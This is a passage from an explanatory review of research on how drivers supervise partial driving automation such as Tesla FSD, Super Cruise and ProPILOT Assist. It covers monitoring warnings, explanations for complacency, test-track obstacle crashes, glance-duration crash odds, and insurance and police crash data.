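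The largest body of data comes from the manufacturer, Tesla. In *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its application for European approval, the company examined 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America in late 2025. Only 2.5 percent came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning, and 0.6 percent followed a request to look at the road. Tesla takes this as evidence that drivers are highly attentive.

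Seven seconds is a short window, however. If lane changes are typical of the rest of the drive, a 2.5 percent chance of a warning in any seven seconds means about one warning every five minutes. Requests to look at the road would come about every 20 minutes. The warning rate is fairly close to that in the Model 3 study, where drivers got a reminder every three or four minutes at 60 mph. The number of warnings also depends on how strict the camera is, since a lenient one would produce few even if drivers looked away a lot.

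Tesla also compared where drivers looked in the five seconds before 28,307 lane changes in Europe. Before moving right, 91.8 percent made at least one relevant check with FSD on, compared with 81.4 percent in manual driving. Before moving left, the figures were 92.4 and 90.7 percent. But a glance at the car's screen counted as a relevant check, so drivers could be recorded as checking without looking at a mirror or window. The drivers were trained safety drivers from Tesla's engineering fleet, who are a poor guide to how customers behave after six months. Tesla says that drives by people without such training gave consistent results.

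On North American highways, the camera detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD on and 1.34 in manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet studies don't control for time of day, which strongly affects fatigue. If people drive manually more often late at night, the comparison would favor FSD even if FSD had no effect on fatigue.

Less evidence is available for BlueCruise. Ford's *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* (2026) reports 1.22 million equipped vehicles, but it measures how much people use the system rather than how well they watch the road.

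### What raters and regulators ask for

Safeguard ratings don't divide by whether a system permits hands-free driving, which suggests that this may not be what matters most. IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Torque News lists the GMC Sierra, which is available with the hands-free Super Cruise, as marginal. The Ford Mustang Mach-E, which offers the hands-free BlueCruise, and the Tesla Model 3 were both rated poor.

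A good rating requires several types of alert to return both the driver's eyes and hands to driving, according to Automotive Fleet. The ratings assess system design rather than how attentive owners are, and the software in some of these cars has probably changed since March 2024.

The United States has no federal performance standards for partial automation, as the NTSB pointed out when it called for some in March 2026. UN Regulation 171, which applies in Europe, is stricter. Tesla asked for exemptions from it so that FSD could skip requests to hold the wheel whenever the camera can monitor the driver, and could start a maneuver even if the system had just warned the driver for inattention. The first exemption would substitute camera monitoring for hands on the wheel. The second is harder to justify on attention grounds, because it would let the car change lanes when its camera suggests that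 the driver isn't paying attention.

### Is it the system or the buyer?

Some people choose a car for its automation. In an IIHS survey described in Automotive Fleet's *Drivers Favor “Hands On” Versions of Partial Automation Systems* (2022), about 66 percent of drivers who preferred hands-on lane centering would buy a car that had it, but fewer than half would buy a hands-free version. Hands-free cars may therefore attract people who already wanted to drive hands-free.

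The 2021 survey provides direct evidence that the two systems' buyers differ. When driving with the automation off, 20 percent of Autopilot users said they took both hands off the wheel for a few seconds at least sometimes, compared with 5 percent of Super Cruise users. Autopilot can't be steering then, so the gap must come largely from the drivers, or from habits they carried over. A quarter of the Autopilot users were under 35, compared with 4 percent of the Super Cruise users. The researchers also interviewed 90 percent of Super Cruise users by phone but only a third of Autopilot users, and people may admit less to an interviewer than on a web form.

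Comparing each group's answers with the system on and off removes some of these differences, and Super Cruise drivers still report the largest increase. This is the surveys' best evidence that hands-free design itself encourages people to do other things. But the comparison doesn't account for people who bought the car in order to do other things, because they would behave much like everyone else with the system off. Marketing is another possible cause. Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) describes Super Cruise commercials in which drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song.

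How researchers recruit drivers may affect survey answers as much as which car those drivers own. In 2021, 19 percent of ProPILOT Assist users said they took both hands off the wheel for a few seconds at least sometimes. In the survey of 1,260 owners two to three years later, 66 percent said they drove with both hands off at least sometimes. For Autopilot, the figure rose from 55 to 81 percent. The later survey recruited entirely from online panels, which may explain part of the increase, although the questions weren't identical and habits may also have changed. The gap between the two systems shrank from 36 points to 15, so any ranking of systems based on one survey could easily change in another.

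Lending people cars avoids the bias from buyers choosing their own, as long as the researchers decide who gets which car. The Utah researchers who worked with the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety used five models and asked participants to leave the automation off one day a week, which also kept them from using it only when it suited them. But each participant drove only one model, so comparing systems still means comparing small groups of different people.

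No on-road study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the same drivers with hands-free use permitted and then forbidden. Software updates could make such a study fairly cheap to run. When Tesla replaced steering checks with a camera, many owners kept the same car and commute, so recordings from before and after the update would compare the same drivers. The update would also have to leave the steering software unchanged, because otherwise a change in attention could just as well result from the car driving better.

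## Is the change over time complacency, learning or fatigue?

Drivers in several studies became more distracted over weeks of use, and some learned to let the car's reminders start before responding. Several explanations fit many of the same recordings, and they lead to different remedies. People often attribute the change to complacency. If drivers do trust the car too much, correcting that trust should help. But they may only be getting used to an unfamiliar car, in which case they would have become more distracted without the automation too.

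### Six explanations

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency arises when other tasks compete with monitoring for attention. It affects both novices and experts, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. On this account, a driver with nothing else to do may supervise the car well, but becomes complacent when a phone competes for attention.

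Vigilance decline doesn't require trust in a machine. In Mackworth's 1948 experiments, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for up to two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour.

Underload is the idea that automation leaves drivers so little to do that they become bored or sleepy. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton describe good performance as depending on a balance between a task's demands and a person's capacity to meet them, which implies that too little demand can also harm performance.

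The other three explanations seem less worrying, at least at first. Drivers may learn when reminders come, save other activities for easy stretches of road, or relax as they get used to the car.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Complacency | Monitoring declines with trouble-free use, mainly when the automation is on and the driver has something else to do |
| Learned timing of reminders | More mild reminders but fewer that escalate |
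| Self-regulation | Drivers do other tasks on easy stretches and drive manually on hard ones |
| Underload | Boredom, sleepiness and low mental effort with the automation on |
| Vigilance decline | Attention falls during a trip and recovers before the next |
| Familiarity with the car | Distraction increases just as much in manual driving |

Several of these explanations could apply to the same driver, and complacency may even be a form of learning. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model that learns by adjusting connections between simple units. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect and the finding that people monitor better if they get control back from time to time. This suggests that people may stop watching an automated task through ordinary learning, because watching rarely makes a difference.

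### Reaction times and brain activity before and after practice

One study, by University of Utah researchers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, bears on most of these explanations. It followed 30 commuters who had never used partial automation. Fourteen drove a Tesla, nine a Volvo XC90, six a Nissan Rogue and one a Cadillac CT6. They took a road test with a researcher in the car, commuted in the same car for six to eight weeks, and then repeated the test.

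In each test, they drove with and without the automation on two highways near Salt Lake City: I-15, which is straight and busy, and I-80, which winds through mountains. A device on the forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a button against the steering wheel. People respond more slowly when driving takes more of their attention. The average response time was 354 milliseconds in a parked car and 450 on the road.

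| Mean response time (milliseconds) | Before practice, manual | Before practice, automation | After practice, manual | After practice, automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-15, straight | 431 | 476 | 419 | 439 |
| I-80, winding | 435 | 483 | 434 | 479 |

At first, drivers responded 45 to 48 milliseconds more slowly with the automation on. After practice, the difference had shrunk to 20 milliseconds on I-15 but was still 45 on I-80.

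The researchers conclude that drivers paid more attention to driving with the automation on than off, and that practice reduced this extra attention on the easier road. They follow the approach of *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), which used the same task to measure how much attention people give to driving. But drivers might also respond faster after practice because supervising has become easier, so response times don't show whether drivers have stopped checking the car or are checking it with less effort.

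The change on I-15 is also less certain than its *p*-value suggests. The statistical model had a separate baseline for each driver but treated the effects of automation and practice as the same for everyone. The roughly 56,000 response times came from only 30 people, so a few drivers who changed a lot could have produced much of the 25-millisecond reduction.

Scalp electrodes recorded theta waves at the front of the head, which strengthen with mental effort, and alpha waves farther back, which weaken as people engage with what they see. If automation left drivers underloaded, theta should fall and alpha should rise. Neither differed significantly between automated and manual driving (*p* = 0.99 and 0.63), and practice didn't change this. *This Is Your Brain on Autopilot 2.0* (McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) is the journal article on this part of the study.

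The physiological data don't support underload, but they aren't strong evidence against it either. Alpha differed slightly between the two highways, but it didn't differ significantly between driving and responding to vibrations in a parked car (*p* = 0.23), so it could easily miss mild boredom. Boredom was also unlikely during the test because a researcher was in the car, the device vibrated every few seconds and each stretch lasted only about 15 minutes, judging by the number of vibrations.

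### What happened on the commutes

Between the two tests, the researchers let participants use the automation on most days but told them to leave it off one day a week. Coders covered the automation's icons on their monitors while labeling the drivers' behavior. They coded 297 hours of highway driving, including 124 with the automation on.

This design provides two kinds of manual driving for comparison: stretches when drivers could have used the automation but chose not to, and the days when they had to drive manually.

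| Share of driving time | Automation on | Manual by choice | Manual on instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a smartphone | 11.2% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Texting | 4.7% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Any visual-manual task | 11.9% | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| Fidgeting | 6.9% | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| Visible signs of fatigue | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Drivers texted significantly more and looked more tired with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually. Neither difference was significant in comparison with the days when they had to drive manually. Listening to the radio was the only secondary task that was clearly more common with the automation on.

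The likely reason is that drivers took over when driving was harder and put their phones down at the same time. They used the automation 73 percent of the time in good conditions but 61 percent when there were two or more difficulties, such as slow traffic and roadworks.

Even the comparison with instructed manual driving isn't quite fair, because the manual days include the hard stretches on which drivers would have switched the automation off. Comparing whole days is better. On days that allowed automation, it was on for 77 percent of the driving, so drivers used their phones for roughly 0.77 × 11.2 + 0.23 × 8.4, or 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 10.4 percent on manual days. Visual-manual tasks took up 11.2 percent of the time on days that allowed automation and 10.9 percent on manual days. For texting, the figures were 4.3 and 3.8 percent.

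This suggests that drivers mostly moved their phone use to stretches when the car was steering, rather than using their phones more overall. But the estimates are imprecise. The published statistics imply that phone use with the automation on could have been anywhere from about 2 percentage points lower than on the days without it to 3.5 points higher, an increase of about a third.

Drivers also became more distracted over the weeks. Phone use rose from 4.6 percent of the time in the first week to 13.2 percent in the last weeks, but not detectably faster with the automation on (*p* = 0.91). Texting rose from 0.4 percent in the first week to 4.4 percent in the second, then stayed between 3 and 5.3 percent. This sudden jump looks more like people getting comfortable in a borrowed car than trust building gradually. Signs of fatigue didn't change significantly.

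The increase in attention reminders across four makes of car, described earlier, comes from these same drivers. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety report, some of them treated the warnings as a nuisance they could quickly silence with gentle pressure on the wheel.

The drivers also filled in a survey every two weeks, and 20 of them completed all four. Their average trust in the automation rose from 3.25 to 3.75 on a five-point scale. Over time, they agreed more that they did other things while the car drove, but also that they stayed totally focused on the road. Both increases were statistically significant, though the two claims are hard to reconcile. Ratings of boredom, sleepiness and mind-wandering were the same at the end as at the start.

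The study may have made complacency less likely by having drivers go without the automation one day a week, which owners don't normally do. In laboratory tasks, people are known to monitor better when they get control back from time to time. The effect may have been small in this study, because a week is much longer than the intervals in a laboratory session.

### Looking straight at the obstacle

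The Utah study recorded what drivers did on ordinary commutes but not whether they would have caught a serious failure. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this with 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. In two of the experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit an obstacle while looking at it.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes these two experiments in detail. Participants sat behind the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that appeared to drive itself flawlessly at up to 70 km/h (43 mph), but a safety driver was controlling it from the back seat. The researchers told participants beforehand that they had to supervise the car and that it might not deal with objects in the lane. Participants also received reminders if they looked away too often or for too long.

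After 30 minutes behind another vehicle, the test car came over a crest, and the driver could see a stationary object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, in the lane about 11 seconds ahead. The lead vehicle then blocked the driver's view of the object before suddenly changing lanes, which left the driver about three seconds to react. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

All but one of the 76 drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Yet a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and almost half never started to steer. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't.

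After the event, 46 drivers reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, and 26 reported low trust. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group. Drivers in that group typically began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust, a difference of about 16 meters at 70 km/h.

The researchers asked about trust only after the event, so the crash may have affected the answers. A driver who had just hit a garbage bag had good reason to say they had expected the car to stop. But the late steering is harder to explain this way, and it fits what the drivers said.

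To avoid a crash, a driver has to see the object, realize that the car won't deal with it, and act. Eye-tracking cameras can verify only the first step. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to deal with an obstacle wait for the car to act, so the obstacle grows larger in their view before they react. By the time they realize the car won't act, it may be too late to avoid a crash.

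There may also be a physical reason. When driving manually, people steer where they look, and automatic steering breaks this link between eyes and hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked farther ahead but were less stable when they took over to avoid an obstacle.

Where drivers look still gives some information about their readiness. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) examined the half hour before the obstacle appeared for 54 of the drivers. Three patterns were associated with crashing: looking at the road ahead too little, keeping the gaze fixed near its center, and responding slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined them was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed, but there were so few crashes that it needs testing on new drivers. The second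 pattern is a problem for most glance studies, which would count a fixed stare at the road as good supervision.

The experiment could reveal all this because the researchers staged a failure that a commuter might not meet in years. But each driver met the obstacle only once, after half an hour of use, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have been more or less likely to crash after two months of commuting, when they might have trusted the car more or learned what it couldn't do. Studies of ordinary driving cover that longer period but rarely include such a failure.

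### How well each explanation fits

In the Utah commutes, distraction increased by a similar amount with and without the automation, which best fits drivers becoming familiar with the car. But in two groups in the Volvo trial, distraction grew faster with Pilot Assist on, and in the Virginia Tech study of adaptation, high-risk tasks increased only with the automation on. Familiarity with the car therefore probably accounts for some of the change, but not all of it.

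Self-regulation explains where drivers use the automation and their phones. It fits the Utah comparison of whole days, the preference of Super Cruise owners for light traffic, and the timely takeovers that MIT researchers called functional vigilance. It explains change less well, because the Utah drivers used the automation about as much in the last weeks as in the first. Self-regulation also protects drivers only from difficulties they can foresee. The drivers on the test track had no reason to think the road had become harder until the vehicle in front moved aside.

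The main evidence for learned timing is that the Model 3 drivers got more mild reminders but fewer that escalated. However, reminders can't explain why the Utah drivers also used their phones more when driving manually, since the reminders concerned the automation.

Underload has the least support. The Utah drivers responded more slowly to the vibrations with the automation on, which suggests that they had less attention to spare. They didn't report becoming more bored, and they fidgeted most on days without the automation. Their alpha waves didn't become stronger, as they should have if sleepiness had slowed their responses. Long night drives could be different, but neither the commutes nor the road tests cover them.

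Vigilance decline is a poor explanation for change over weeks, because vigilance recovers between trips. It could explain such change only if trips became longer or drivers tired faster with practice. The Tesla owners in MIT's recordings began looking away as soon as they switched Autopilot on, rather than after half an hour. The Utah recordings averaged 28 minutes, which is too short to show much of a decline like the one Mackworth found.

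The remaining explanation is complacency. The Volvo and Virginia Tech results look like complacency, since distraction grew with use of the automation and the other tasks competed with supervision. The test-track crashes show that drivers can expect too much of a car even when they are watching the road. But complacency means paying less attention than the car's reliability warrants, and none of the studies of everyday driving measured that reliability.

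### Complacency or reasonable trust?

If a car almost never makes a dangerous mistake, checking it less often can be sensible, even though it breaks the manufacturer's rules. To judge whether a driver is complacent, one needs to know how often the car fails and what share of these failures the driver would catch. If people are willing to accept a certain rate of missed failures, then

share the driver must catch = 1 − (acceptable rate of missed failures ÷ rate of failures)

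Suppose that the acceptable rate is one missed failure per 100,000 miles. This number is invented, and so are the failure rates below.

| Dangerous failures by the car | Share the driver must catch |
|---|---|
| One per 1,000 miles | 99% |
| One per 20,000 miles | 80% |
| One per 100,000 miles | None |

A driver who would catch 90 percent is complacent in the first car and more careful than necessary in the second, even though a recording of the driver's eyes might look the same in both.

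Drivers can't judge their car's reliability well from their own experience. The Virginia owners averaged 50 hours with speed and steering automated. By the rule of three, someone who has driven for 50 hours without a dangerous failure can rule out only failure rates above about one every 17 hours, or one every 1,000 miles at 60 mph. With the numbers above, that driver should still be catching 99 percent of failures, even after about a year without trouble. Drivers may also know how the car has performed for other people, which could justify more trust than their own trips do.

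By this standard, the test-track drivers who expected the car to avoid the obstacle were complacent. Half an hour without a failure does not rule out a rate as high as six failures an hour, and the researchers had told them that objects in the lane could be a problem. It is much harder to call the commuters in Utah or Boston complacent, because nobody knows how often their cars would have failed dangerously or how many of those failures they would have missed.

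Researchers can't get either number from data on glances and phone use. They would have to count how often a given car and software version fails on a given kind of road, including harmless failures the driver never notices. They would also have to safely stage failures for drivers who have used the system for months and don't expect a test.

A more direct test would be to give two groups of similar drivers different versions of the automation, one of which makes mistakes more often, without telling them which they have. If the group with the less reliable version watched the road more closely and caught enough of its failures, those drivers would be basing their trust on the evidence. If both groups relaxed equally over the weeks, the drivers with the less reliable version would be the complacent ones.

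## Can crash risk be inferred from where drivers look?

In manual driving, people who look away from the road for more than two seconds have about twice the odds of a crash or near-crash. That figure comes from people who were steering and braking for themselves, so it doesn't carry over directly to a car that does both. Drivers tend to take more long looks away with partial automation on, but that alone doesn't show that the automation makes crashes more likely.

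### Where the two-second figure comes from

The figure comes from Virginia Tech's 100-Car study. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) compared six-second clips of crashes and near-crashes with 5,000 clips of ordinary driving. Each event clip covered the five seconds before a conflict began, for instance when the car ahead started to brake, and the one second after. The researchers left out events in which the participant was not at fault or was hit from behind by another car.

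Each odds ratio below compares a total time that the driver's eyes were off the road ahead during a clip with not looking away at all. The 95 percent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Total time looking away, out of 6 seconds | All glances | Without looks at mirrors or out of side windows |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 s | 1.31 (0.91–1.89) | 1.13 (0.67–1.92) |
| 0.5 to 1.0 s | 0.82 (0.60–1.13) | 1.12 (0.79–1.59) |
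| 1.0 to 1.5 s | 0.92 (0.65–1.31) | 1.14 (0.79–1.65) |
| 1.5 to 2.0 s | 1.26 (0.89–1.79) | 1.41 (0.98–2.04) |
| Over 2.0 s | 2.19 (1.72–2.78) | 2.27 (1.79–2.86) |

Only the ratios for more than two seconds are clearly above 1. That time can be the total of several glances, such as three of 0.8 seconds, although people often describe the finding as if it were about single glances. The researchers put all times above two seconds into one category, so the data don't show that the risk jumps at two seconds.

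Most of the events were near-crashes. In a related analysis of events involving inattention, Klauer and colleagues counted 240 near-crashes and 39 crashes. Any contact that measurably transferred energy could count as a crash, so the ratios provide little information about serious crashes.

Each car supplied about the same share of the ordinary clips as of the events. This makes differences between drivers, like those between Anna and Ben, less likely to be mistaken for effects of their behavior. But the ordinary clips could still come from easier roads or lighter traffic. When researchers later compared the 100-Car events with more closely matched clips, the odds ratio fell to 1.6 (1.3 to 2.0). A later project with other recordings found 2.1 (1.2 to 3.6) with matched clips and 2.0 (1.2 to 3.2) with random ones. The basic result has held up, though the ratio could well be closer to 1.5 than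 to 2.

### Why a long look away is dangerous

A long look away does harm only if something changes ahead and the driver sees it too late.

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, two seconds apart, when the first brakes hard. If the second can brake as hard, its driver avoids a collision by starting to brake within two seconds of the first. A driver who needs one second to react after looking up therefore has to look up within one second of the first car braking.

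A 0.8-second glance always ends in time to avoid a collision, whenever the braking starts. In a three-second glance, braking that starts during the first two seconds would lead to a collision. Three one-second glances take the driver's eyes off the road for just as long but contain no such period, provided the driver sees enough of the road between them.

The recordings fit this explanation. In the later project, drivers became increasingly likely to be looking away in the seconds before a crash or near-crash began. In the 100-Car data, the longest glance away averaged about 1.6 seconds in crashes, over half a second more than in near-crashes.

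Drivers who looked away only for driving-related reasons, such as checking a mirror, had lower odds of a crash or near-crash than in normal driving (odds ratio 0.45). Checking a mirror is unlikely to prevent a collision with the car ahead, so Klauer and colleagues suggest that drivers who check their mirrors are generally alert. Glances therefore reflect the driver's state as well as contributing to crashes.

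### What changes when the car steers and brakes

Adaptive cruise control normally slows the car when the one ahead brakes, so a three-second glance away from the road that would have caused a collision in manual driving usually has no consequences.

The driver is still responsible for whatever the automation can't handle, and those events may be harder. The NTSB gives an example in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Above 65 mph, the cruise control in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E doesn't slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this design to avoid sudden braking for signs or bridges that the sensors mistake for cars. Automatic emergency braking can still respond, but only if the radar and camera together detect a real obstacle with high confidence. Ford told investigators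 that it wouldn't expect current systems to do this in conditions like those of the two crashes they examined, which happened at night and at highway speed.

A driver who relies on this system is therefore least likely to get help when approaching a stopped car at more than 65 mph. The automation can also create dangers, for instance by steering toward a barrier.

Watching the road may also protect drivers less when they use automation. In the test-track experiments of Victor and colleagues, more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it. This could make long glances away from the road appear safer with automation than in manual driving. Suppose drivers in manual cars miss 1 percent of hazards when watching the road and 10 percent when looking away, while drivers using automation miss 20 and 40 percent. Looking away then multiplies the chance of a miss by ten in manual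 cars but only by two with automation, even though drivers using automation miss more hazards in both cases.

Manual driving has also changed since the 100-Car study. The cars in that study had no automatic emergency braking, which now prevents many of the collisions that used to follow a long glance away from the road, or makes them less severe.

### A formula with three factors

An odds ratio compares looking away with not looking away, so it leaves out how often drivers face a hazard at all. A simple formula includes it:

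risk per mile = events per mile that need the driver × chance of a long look away at that moment × chance of not recovering

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the last factor for now. In manual driving, 0.1 events per mile need the driver, and the chance that the driver is taking a long look away during one is 2 percent. The two therefore coincide 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times per mile, or twice every 1,000 miles. With automation, the car handles most events, so only 0.005 per mile need the driver, but the chance of a long look away rises to 10 percent. The two then coincide 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005 times per mile, or once every 2,000 miles.

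In this example, drivers are five times as likely to be looking away at the wrong moment, yet the automation reduces the number of dangerous coincidences by three quarters. Several changes would reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Manual, per mile | Automation, per mile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| The automation leaves the driver 0.025 events per mile instead of 0.005 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
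| The chance of a long look away with automation is 50% instead of 10% | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
| Manual driving has 0.02 events per mile instead of 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

The lower rate for manual driving is perhaps the most realistic of these changes. People use automation mainly on highways in easy conditions, where manual drivers also face fewer hazards than in town. If 0.1 events per mile is an average over all roads, it is too high a baseline for automated driving.

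A difference in how often drivers fail to recover could also reverse which group has the higher crash risk. If manual drivers fail to recover 5 percent of the time, they have 0.0001 crashes per mile. If drivers using automation fail 25 percent of the time, because the remaining events are harder or the drivers expect the car to act, they have 0.000125. Smaller changes could combine to have the same effect. Twice as many events, a 50 percent higher chance of a long look away and a 50 percent higher chance of not recovering would together multiply the risk by 4.5, enough to cancel the automation's fourfold advantage.

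The formula also leaves out crashes by drivers who were looking at the road. If drivers using automation fail to respond to 5 percent of the events that occur when they aren't taking a long look away, that adds 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.00023 crashes per mile, nearly twice the 0.000125 from long looks away. In this case, even perfect glance data would miss most of the risk.

Studies of everyday driving can estimate the share of time that drivers spend on long looks away, but estimating crash risk requires the chance that a driver is in the middle of one when an event occurs. The share of time will overstate that chance if drivers save their long looks for empty stretches of road, but it may be about right if the automation fails without any visible warning.

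Hard braking is only an indirect measure of how often events need the driver to respond. LeBlanc and colleagues compared 105,748 passes over stretches of road, matched by vehicle, place and time of day. In mostly free-flowing traffic, braking harder than 2.6 meters per second squared was 37 percent less frequent with Super Cruise on than in other driving. Sudden conflicts may have been rarer, but hard braking would also be less frequent if the car braked earlier and more smoothly for the same hazards, or if drivers switched the system off when they saw trouble coming.

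### Simulated crashes

Researchers can combine the three factors in a computer simulation. Morando and colleagues offer their model of back-and-forth glances as an ingredient for such simulations. In outline, one works like this:

1. Choose an event, such as a car ahead braking hard. It can come from a recorded crash or near-crash, with the real driver's reaction removed.
2. Draw a sequence of glances from the model and decide at what point in it the event begins.
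3. Have the simulated driver look up when the glance ends, then react and brake after a set delay.
4. Calculate whether the cars collide, and how fast.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, and weight each kind of event by how often it happens per mile.

In the glance model, manual driving differs only slightly from driving with ACC and lane-keeping aid. The median look away from the car's path lasted 0.83 seconds in manual driving and 0.85 seconds with assistance, and the means were 0.94 and 0.98 seconds. In both cases, drivers spent about half of the glance sequences looking at the path ahead.

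The published values are enough for a rough simulation of the two cars described earlier, with a gap of two seconds, a reaction time of one second and no braking by the automation:

| | Manual glances, 1-second reaction | Assisted glances, 1-second reaction | Assisted glances, 1.5-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up too late, if looking away when the braking starts | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| Collides, counting the half of the time spent looking ahead | 9% | 10% | 25% |

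In the simulation, the measured difference in glances raises the chance of a collision by about one percentage point, while adding half a second to the reaction time raises it by 15 points. Such a delay is plausible, given the slow responses to automation failures in Young and Stanton's experiments. But the glance data don't measure reaction time, so the researcher has to assume the delay, which affects the result more than the glances do.

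The calculation also assumes that the braking is equally likely to start at any moment, but drivers often anticipate a hazard and keep their eyes on the road. Morando and colleagues used only glances from daytime driving with no other vehicle within 50 meters, and drivers in the same recordings looked at the road more when a vehicle was closer. A simulation that applies these glances to dense traffic may therefore overestimate the number of crashes.

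The assumption that the automation doesn't brake matters even more, because a simulated crash rate has to account for how often the automation fails to brake, which can't be estimated from glance data. Simulations are more useful for comparing two designs, such as warning drivers after three seconds or after five, under the same assumptions.

### Insurance claims and police reports

Crash records document real crashes, so they don't depend on assumptions about reaction times. So far, they show no clear benefit or harm from partial automation.

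IIHS (2024) describes a 2021 insurance-claims analysis by its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8 percent lower for 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking than for those without. Adding the ProPILOT Assist automation brought no further reduction. BMW's automation also added no significant benefit beyond that of the other features. But claims data don't show what kind of road a crash happened on, and they include many minor low-speed collisions that highway automation couldn't affect.

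Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, used police reports from 17 states on the same Nissan and BMW models. The study counted only rear-end and lane departure crashes, which the automation might prevent, so that any benefit would be easiest to find. The table compares crash rates per mile for Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and Rogues that had only the relevant crash-avoidance features. A value below 1 means a lower crash rate with ProPILOT Assist.

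| Type of crash | Highways and other limited-access roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |

Cars with the automation had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on highways, but the difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom have used the automation. Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. Better headlights may be one reason, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the difference in highway lane departures was largest in the dark.

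For BMWs, the rate of lane departure crashes on highways was 0.89 times that of cars with only lane departure prevention (0.68 to 1.17). This may look like evidence that the automation makes little difference, but Cicchino didn't know when drivers had it on. If they use it for a share *u* of their highway miles, and it multiplies the crash rate by *k* while it is on, then

ratio for the whole fleet = (1 − *u*) + *u* × *k*

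Volvo drivers in an earlier trial had the automation on for 8 to 20 percent of their highway miles, depending on the software version. If the BMW drivers used theirs for 20 percent, a system that prevented every lane departure crash while it was on would lower the ratio only to 0.80, and one that made such crashes 85 percent more likely while it was on would raise the ratio only to 1.17. Both values are within the confidence interval, so the result is compatible with either a very safe system or a quite dangerous one.

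Crash data that show whether the automation was on would help a great deal, but they are scarce. Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*, found eight relevant crashes of Super Cruise cars on roads where the system works. The system was on around the time of only one crash, and it may have stopped working properly before the collision. Owners used Super Cruise for about 18 percent of their driving on these roads, so we would expect about one of the eight crashes to involve it even if it had no effect on risk.

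The sample is far too small to rule out a large effect. Even if Super Cruise doubled the crash rate, there would be about a 25 percent chance that it was on in at most one of the eight crashes. Leslie and colleagues say that their result does not establish that there is no effect. Some of them worked for General Motors, which also paid for the study.

The larger Super Cruise fleet studied by LeBlanc and colleagues sent no automatic collision notifications during 2.8 million miles with the system on. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the notification rate is about one per 940,000 miles. This result is somewhat reassuring about severe crashes, but the researchers gave no comparable rate for manual driving on the same roads, and a minor crash might not trigger a notification.

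The evidence is much stronger for features that intervene in emergencies. UMTRI (2026), the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, matched about 12 million General Motors vehicles to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. To account for differences in how much people drive, the researchers compared crashes a feature might prevent with crashes it couldn't, such as being hit from behind. Automatic emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes with injuries by 57 percent, and lane keep assist led to 14 percent fewer injury crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. UMTRI gives no such figure for partial automation. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) similarly reports growing benefits from bundles of such features in Mazdas.

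These results matter for partial automation because cars that have it usually have emergency braking too. A fleet of cars with automation may crash less than older cars simply because of the emergency braking. Comparing the fleet with cars that have the same emergency features, as Cicchino and Leslie and colleagues did, avoids crediting automation with that difference.

### What federal investigators found

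The NTSB examines individual crashes in far more detail than a police report does. Its *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the highway and an exit ramp. The car hit a damaged crash cushion at about 71 mph, and the driver died. Investigators concluded that he hadn't responded because he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. They also found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed to his inattention.

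In this case, the automation created the hazard that the driver needed to notice. This hazard doesn't exist in manual driving, so a risk estimate that starts with manual driving hazards and subtracts those the car can handle would omit it.

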